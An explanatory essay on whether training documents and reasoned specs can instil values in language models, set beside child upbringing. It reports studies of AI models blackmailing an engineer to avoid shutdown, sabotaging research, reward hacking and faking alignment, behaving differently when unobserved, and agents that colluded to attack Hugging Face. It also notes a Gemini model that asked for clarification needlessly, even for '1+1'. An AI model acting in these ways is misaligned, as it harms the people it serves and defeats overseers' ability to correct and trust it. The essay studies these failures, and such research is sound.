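| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

This result has held up better than the cheese experiment. Baines and colleagues tested the trained models that Li and colleagues had released. They measured 3 and 11 percent for the combination of documents and fine-tuning, and nearly the same figures as before for the comparison method. They also retrained both models and got similar results.

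The documents may help less as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every size, and sometimes needed 40 to 60 times fewer examples to match the other models. But with the most examples, and when those examples included reasoning, Qwen3 committed almost no harmful acts with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

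In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that most of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI behaves in dramatic stories. Consistent with this explanation, they found that in a test involving the sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

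The researchers tried to change these expectations by training the model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Training on a large set of both lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. They often narrated the character's thoughts, including how it set boundaries or handled self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues think this psychological detail may matter, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

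### Training with reasons and without

Researchers can vary the reasons they give an AI model much more easily than the reasons parents give a child.

Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, split each rule into many detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful acts more than the bare rules did.

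Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases after training on the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. This makes sense, because someone who knows why a rule exists is less likely to think it permits what it was meant to prevent. But the researchers tested only one set of five rules, and a different set might benefit more from detail.

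Kutasov and colleagues compared two sets of training examples. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical act. The average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

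The reasons may not explain the result, because the two sets of responses also differed in other ways. To get the better responses, the researchers had instructed a model to be transparent, oppose deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, but the responses probably still showed more deference and caution. A fairer test would compare equally cautious responses with and without the reasons.

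The most efficient examples show an assistant giving careful advice to a user who faces a hard choice, such as whether to get around a rule for a good purpose. About 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to roughly 1 percent, the same reduction as 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the tests. The model had learned to act well partly from examples in which it only advised others. But the misconduct rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better.

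Training examples can also teach behavior that nobody intended. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes an attempt to teach a Gemini model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was sensible by itself, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

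### What survives later training

Values learned from training documents are of little use to a developer if the next stage of training removes them. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether such values last by running reinforcement learning on versions of a small Claude model, some of which had already trained on documents about the constitution. Those versions behaved better than the others at the start of reinforcement learning and still did at the end.

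OpenAI found that the effect of its documents mostly vanished outside the two-option questions. The difference from Anthropic's result may come from what the later training rewarded. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and deliberately included no safety training. But the two companies also used different models, documents and tests, so this is only a guess. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

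Baines and colleagues tested how easily later training can undo the effect of training documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one set of documents, the clerks follow a charter and give each run to a qualified crew that has had little work that year. In another set, they choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of a 110-billion-parameter model on one set or the other, then fine-tuned all of them on 8,192 assignments in which both principles favoured the same crew.

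When the principles later conflicted, the copy that had learned about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the copy that had learned about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This is the cheese result on a larger scale. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2 percent) with ones that favoured the opposite principle. After that change, the first copy followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

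This result is understandable, because the other 98 percent of assignments fitted both principles, and every example where the two conflicted favored profit. A new clerk who had read the charter but saw the office ignore it whenever it cost money might also conclude that profit came first. But it is a serious problem for developers, since they can't easily make sure that none of their fine-tuning examples conflict with the spec.

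The same thing happened, less dramatically, with the harmful acts in the email test. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good fine-tuning examples for Qwen2.5 with examples that contradicted the spec. When 2 percent of the examples were bad, the model that had trained on documents committed harmful acts 31 percent of the time, up from 6 percent. Without the documents the figure was 65 percent, so the documents still gave considerable protection. When 20 percent of the examples were bad, the rate reached 67 percent, the same as before any of this training.

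### Reciting a document without acting on it

A model trained on thousands of documents about a charter can usually describe the charter. But it may not follow it, just as a historian of Sparta can describe Spartan norms without living by them.

The trading experiment shows that a model can know and endorse a charter without following it. After fine-tuning that included the 2 percent of conflicting examples, the charter model mostly chose the cheapest crew. In conversation it still remembered the charter and endorsed it about as much as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the problem. In another version, Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and let the model reason before choosing. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

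Google DeepMind had a similar experience. Its early models could list the traits in the documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team needed many weeks to get good results from midtraining, which eventually improved behaviour on most of their tests. The most successful documents explained how to trade one trait off against another and when not to apply a trait.

Kutasov and colleagues were more optimistic. Among their experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. But many of these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve memory and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", which the researchers take as a sign that a model doesn't fully identify with the character in the documents. The difference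 remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that behaved much better in these tests.

Researchers can also test whether a model does more than recite by putting some rules only in the documents. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that required five of the charter's seven rules, while the other two appeared only in the documents. The 110-billion-parameter model followed those two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never seen the documents. A smaller model improved only from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers removed documents that showed clerks applying the two rules and left only general descriptions of them. So part of the original gain probably came from examples in the documents rather than from the descriptions.

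The same weakness appeared with an invented programming language, Python 4, which has odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Further fine-tuning on some of the rules usually made the models worse at using the others. The largest model's use of those other rules fell from about 75 percent of the problems where they applied to about 50 percent after the larger amount of fine-tuning. Coding conventions aren't values, though, and the models may just have learned that the examples showed everything they needed.

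Most of these experiments used one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect leading developers to have better methods than the published ones. The results show that midtraining can fail in these ways, but not how often it does in the models people use.

### Changing what a model learns from a reward

Describing an act differently can also change what a model learns from being rewarded for it. The main evidence concerns reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program may make the program quit before the tests run, so that no test can fail.

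In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat this way in reinforcement learning also began to sabotage AI safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that a model has learned from ordinary text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in general, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthens the other traits of an untrustworthy character.

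To address this, Anthropic added an instruction during training saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method known as inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but they showed much less of the other misconduct. The reward was the same with and without the instruction, so what the models learned depended on how the instruction described cheating.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with another model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned across a range of evaluations. Those that were told cheating counted as good behaviour here scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such instructions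 in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same result with documents instead of an instruction. They generated about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. After training on these documents, the model described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without them. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, four training runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36.

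The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. To test this, they wrote other documents saying that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave more arguments about consequences when it answered ethical questions. The cheese experiment fits this explanation, since a model has little reason to link cream cheese with either affordability or patriotism before it trains on the documents.

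This explanation is plausible but hasn't been properly tested. The two sets of documents differed in topic as well as in whether they contradicted an existing association. In one test, the documents in favour of cheating also made the model somewhat more misaligned before it had learned to cheat, so they may have strengthened the link they were meant to weaken. And 200 million tokens is very little compared with pretraining, so a larger set might work.

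Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that bad behaviour can seem to disappear and then return when a prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without an inoculating instruction, the models later gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of responses. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs, but the rate rose to close to 100 percent when the same instruction was used in testing. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often made them identify as Hitler again.

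These experiments fine-tuned models on fixed answers, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own responses and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own responses and including reasoning each reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, it still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12 percent of the time when given the exact instruction used in training, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's answers.

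In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word for a kind of quarantine and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI systems may behave badly in quarantine but behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with an instruction saying that it was in quarantine. Outside quarantine, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that got the same instruction but no documents. The documents had therefore given the invented word a meaning that affected later learning. Some versions of the advice were in German or Shakespearean English, and the model also used these harmless styles in other conversations.

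The method didn't work reliably with models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the quarantine instruction also brought some of the bad behaviour back. An ordinary instruction, without documents or an invented word, reduced the risky advice even more.

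## Is an AI's training like a child's upbringing?

The comparison between training a machine and bringing up a child goes back to the beginnings of AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing asked how to build a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation. He estimated that writing the whole program by hand would take sixty people fifty years, at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day. He suggested instead writing a simpler program that imitates a child's mind, and then educating it.

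Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He thought the first "child machine", built to be taught like a child, would probably learn badly, so experimenters would have to teach one, see how well it learned and then try another. He likened this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it.

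The machine would learn partly from reward and punishment signals, which make it more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. But Turing thought these could only be part of its education, because they carry so little information. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the poem *Casabianca* by asking yes-or-no questions and is hit for every no, and remarked that the child would end up very sore. If a poem has 250 words and each could be any of about 1,000, ten questions are enough to identify one word (since 2^10 = 1,024), so the whole poem takes about 2,500. If half the answers are no, the child is hit about 1,250 times.

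Turing's solution was to add an "unemotional" channel, such as a language. Rewards and punishments could teach the machine to obey orders in that language, and the teacher could then use orders for much of the teaching. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine has already accepted that whatever the teacher says is true, it starts on the homework, because its designer has made it act on every order it accepts. Children and language models are different because both can know a rule and not follow it.

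### The argument from analogy

The hope that documents can shape an AI's values often rests on a comparison with children. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Language models learn human concepts of value, such as honesty, from text.
2. Some part of training ties a model's behaviour to those concepts.
3. The tie holds in new situations and when nobody is watching.
4. So developers can direct a model by choosing its documents, much as a culture directs a child.

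Beren Millidge argues optimistically that if people get most of their values from concepts they learn through language, a model trained on similar text should form similar concepts. Millidge expects these concepts to improve automatically as models grow, but is less sure that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue the right ones. Rewarding an honest answer might make the model more honest, but it might also make its answers more polite or longer. Millidge suggests telling the model in words why it earned the reward, which is close to Turing's idea of an unemotional channel.

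Millidge also sees an advantage in training an AI over raising a child. People's innate drives often conflict with the values they profess, and developers don't have to build those drives into an AI, so it could follow the values people profess rather than copy their behavior. But if, as Millidge accepts, people's values move them to act by drawing on motives they already have, an AI without human drives would need some other motivation to act on its values.

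*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that take their goals from language. It builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children gradually turn what adults say to them into speech addressed to themselves. One system, IMAGINE, receives descriptions of what it has done and learns to produce such descriptions itself. It then recombines the words to describe things it has never done, and tries to do them. For example, an agent that can grasp blue objects and put green ones on the table might set itself the goal of putting a blue one on the table. Since the words come from people, the new goals reflect people's categories and interests.

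Language clearly supplies the target here, but the drive comes from the programmers, who designed the agent to pursue whatever goals it sets itself. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to culture may not be enough to produce an agent that learns socially on its own, and that programmers may also have to build in a readiness to share intentions and cooperate. They still think that people who train models should choose the cultural input as carefully as they raise their children. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in a *Presidential Column* for the Association for Psychological Science, similarly recommends looking to parents, babysitters and preschool teachers for help making a machine want what people want.

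### Learning the concepts

The claim that models learn human concepts of value is the easiest to accept, since a model can't predict text about honest people and liars very well without somehow representing the difference. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote on this question, contrasts this with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make people care about spreading their genes as such, because nobody had that concept until recently, whereas a language model acquires the concept of honesty early in its training. Carlsmith thinks this makes the concept more likely to shape what the model is motivated to do, although a model could understand honesty without caring about it.

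Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise. Carlsmith warns that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects, presumably because familiar concepts are much easier to spot than strange ones.

The text also contains plenty that no parent would choose to teach. Colas and colleagues call language models imperfect models of culture because they pick up false information and harmful biases. Even a culture's sincere beliefs can mislead a learner. The belief that the sun goes round the earth, for example, delayed a better theory. Colas and colleagues would therefore like agents to check some of what they have been told, as we ask older children to do.

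### Tying behaviour to the concepts

A boy who hears his uncles swear every day learns to expect swearing, but he may not swear himself. Pretraining doesn't separate expecting from doing in this way, because a model continues a text by writing what it predicts a person would write next. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes this as turning observations into behaviour, and argues that language models do what they do almost entirely because people would do it in similar circumstances.

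Pretraining ties a model's behaviour to human concepts without any reward, but it teaches the model to imitate everything people write, so a pretrained model can continue a swindler's letter as readily as a doctor's. Developers then use fine-tuning to make one kind of character much more likely than the rest.

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that makes real or imagined approval feel good. Byrnes argues that language models behave to some extent as if they had this drive, because they imitate people, who do have it. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side on language models, but is much more worried about agents that learn mainly from reward,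 which would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it into the reward function.

In Byrnes's example, someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice their robot following the rules. It might seem that the robot would come to take pride in following rules, as a well-brought-up child does. Byrnes argues that it would instead come to want people to notice it following the rules, and would be willing to deceive them. (The button has to be secret because a robot that knew about it would want somebody to press it, and might eventually grab it.)

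A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the robot earns 3 points when its owner sees it follow a rule, and gains 1 point from a shortcut that breaks the rule. The owner can see it a fraction q of the time. The average rewards are:

- Always follow the rule: 3q
- Follow it only when the owner can see: 3q + (1 − q)

If q is 0.8, these come to 2.4 and 2.6, so the training favours cheating in private. If the owner is always watching, both come to 3, so the reward doesn't favour either one.

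Suppose imagining the owner's approval is worth 2 points whenever the robot follows the rule while alone. Always following it then earns 2.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.8, which is more than 2.6. Approval Reward can make this difference because it responds to what someone is thinking as well as to what they do. Byrnes reports that almost all reward functions in the research literature don't do this.

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Scott Alexander points out that punished children face the same ambiguity. If Byrnes is right, Approval Reward is a large part of why punishment teaches most children more than how to avoid getting caught.

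Following the rule might become an acquired incentive for the robot, as the cue did for the rats that kept working for the cue after the sugar was spoiled. Byrnes thinks the robot would never learn such a desire, and would promptly unlearn it if it did. That seems likely if the robot keeps learning and often has chances to cheat safely, but it is less clear if the robot stops learning before it discovers those chances.

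Programmers could try to build Approval Reward into an AI, but Byrnes says that nobody knows how, and that the details are unclear even in people. Companies may also have commercial reasons not to try. Even if an AI had Approval Reward, it might not work as intended. One reader of Byrnes's essay described replacing the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character he chose. He began to feel proud of selfish acts, a feeling he had almost never had before. An AI that could choose whose approval to imagine might pick someone who is easy to please.

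Many current systems don't fit neatly into either of Byrnes's categories, because they begin by imitating human text and then go through a lot of reinforcement learning. Experiments are needed to show how much of the imitation survives, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's results with training documents suggest different answers.

### New situations and private conduct

Upbringing is useful because children apply it in situations where their parents gave no instructions. Carlsmith thinks language models already do this fairly well, since quite basic training methods have made them behave acceptably on many kinds of request that the training didn't cover. He complains that people who worry about AI often count each case of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. His complaint seems fair, though models seldom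 have much to gain by behaving badly on ordinary requests.

The experiments with training documents had mixed results. Anthropic's stories about admirable AI systems helped in tests that didn't resemble the stories, but the model that had learned the shipping charter mostly abandoned it after a few contrary examples. A child might also drop a rule that adults kept ignoring, but we would then doubt that the child had internalized it.

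Tests of private conduct are harder to interpret for a model than for a child. Experimenters can leave a child alone with a forbidden toy and watch through a hidden camera. A model may have been trained on descriptions of such tests and may treat an apparently private situation as one, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it treated the situation as truly private.

Carlsmith also argues that developers can settle for less than a good upbringing. An AI that sorts pictures of cats only has to get enough of them right, and it doesn't have to see them as people do. In the same way, an AI might reliably turn down chances to seize power for reasons that no person would recognise. But strange motives make it harder to predict what a model will do in a new case, and Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on them in AI systems smarter than we are.

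### How a child differs from a model

Yudkowsky objects to the analogy because he thinks an upbringing works only on a mind with the right innate machinery. He compares it to the way some animals grow thicker fur when the weather turns cold. The cold doesn't contain the instructions for making fur, and another species might freeze. Growing fur in response to cold takes more innate machinery than growing it all the time. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* likewise rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving human family would be enough to make it safe.

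This objection is strong against raising a robot like a baby and expecting it to turn out well. It is weaker against language models, because in pretraining they learn to imitate the writing of many people who have already been brought up. A model can write what an ashamed person would write without having whatever makes a child feel ashamed. But if it lacks whatever produces such feelings in people, there is less reason to expect it to respond to later experience as a person would.

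The order of learning also differs. A baby feels hunger, pain and comfort long before it understands a sentence, so it already cares about some things when it learns words like "good" and "naughty". A language model gets an enormous amount of text first and rewards later. This order might help developers, because the model already has concepts that rewards can attach to. Early habits may also be hard to change. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025), which found that language models resist further training and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. OpenAI's results show that some effects of the early documents can still be lost in later training.

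Turing thought a machine could be educated without a body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller lacked only sight and hearing. She could still feel hunger and affection, and a teacher spelled words into her hand, so her case doesn't show that a child could learn without a body. Pretraining also lacks two-way communication, because nobody answers the model.

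Children have more say in what they learn than models do. They copy people they admire, and a teenager can ignore a lecture. Millidge points out that people discount sources they distrust, whereas a model in pretraining learns from whatever text it gets. Developers therefore have more control over a model's training text than parents have over a child's influences. They can also train many copies and compare them, as Turing hoped. But a child who admires his grandmother can give her opinion more weight than he would give the same opinion on an anonymous website. It isn't clear that anything in pretraining gives a company's constitution this kind of extra weight.

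Finally, children live among people who can praise them, scold them or refuse to play with them, and they keep getting this kind of feedback throughout their lives. Byrnes thinks human institutions depend on such feedback. If 99 percent of police officers take pride in being honest and are willing to act against the rest, they have a good chance of controlling corruption. Byrnes expects advanced AI systems without Approval Reward to follow rules only when doing so benefits them, which would give them little reason to keep one another honest.

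AI agents can already influence one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on hacking tests found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes agents copying one another's message conventions and pressing others to risk their own tasks for the group. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after a peer objected. But in an AI-assisted classification of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 showed interest in how the test was scored and only 21 in helping their peers. Wijk and colleagues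 did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, though a researcher told them that some of it might come from training to collaborate. Their investigation also relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes. The findings show that agents affected what others did, but not that they gave one another new goals.

### Observations that would help

A model that behaves honestly may only be imitating honest people, so a better test would use a norm that nobody has held. Researchers could write documents that explain an invented norm, then give the model tasks in which it would benefit from breaking the norm and nobody seems to be checking. If the model kept to the norm, and a copy given the same fine-tuning but not the documents did not, the argument from analogy would look much stronger. The argument would look weaker if the model followed the norm only when the task mentioned a supervisor.

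Researchers could also test Byrnes's account of the robot by training agents by reinforcement alone, without human text or anything like Approval Reward, and varying how often a supervisor can see them. If he is right, the agents will learn to break rules when they are out of sight. If they kept obeying the rules long after finding out that they could break them without being punished, ordinary reward would teach rule-following better than he thinks. Researchers could repeat the experiment with language models and check whether the difference between how the models behave when observed and unobserved grows as reinforcement learning continues. If it did, that would suggest that the reward was gradually replacing what the models had learned by imitation.

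To test whether a model picks up values from some characters more than others, researchers could train it on stories in which an admired character and a despised one hold different values, each mentioned equally often. A model that adopted the admired character's values would be learning a little like a child with prestige bias, the tendency to copy people whom others respect. If only the number of mentions mattered, developers would have to worry more about how often a value appears than about who holds it.

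To test whether the influence of peers lasts, researchers could have some agents work alongside others that cheat, and some alongside others that refuse to, while continuing to train them on what they do. Each agent would then work alone on a new kind of task. If the two groups soon behaved alike, they would resemble Hadza who have moved to a new camp. If the agents that had worked with cheats kept cheating even when it gained them nothing, that would suggest their peers had influenced more than their beliefs about what works, though the extra training might also have made cheating a habit.
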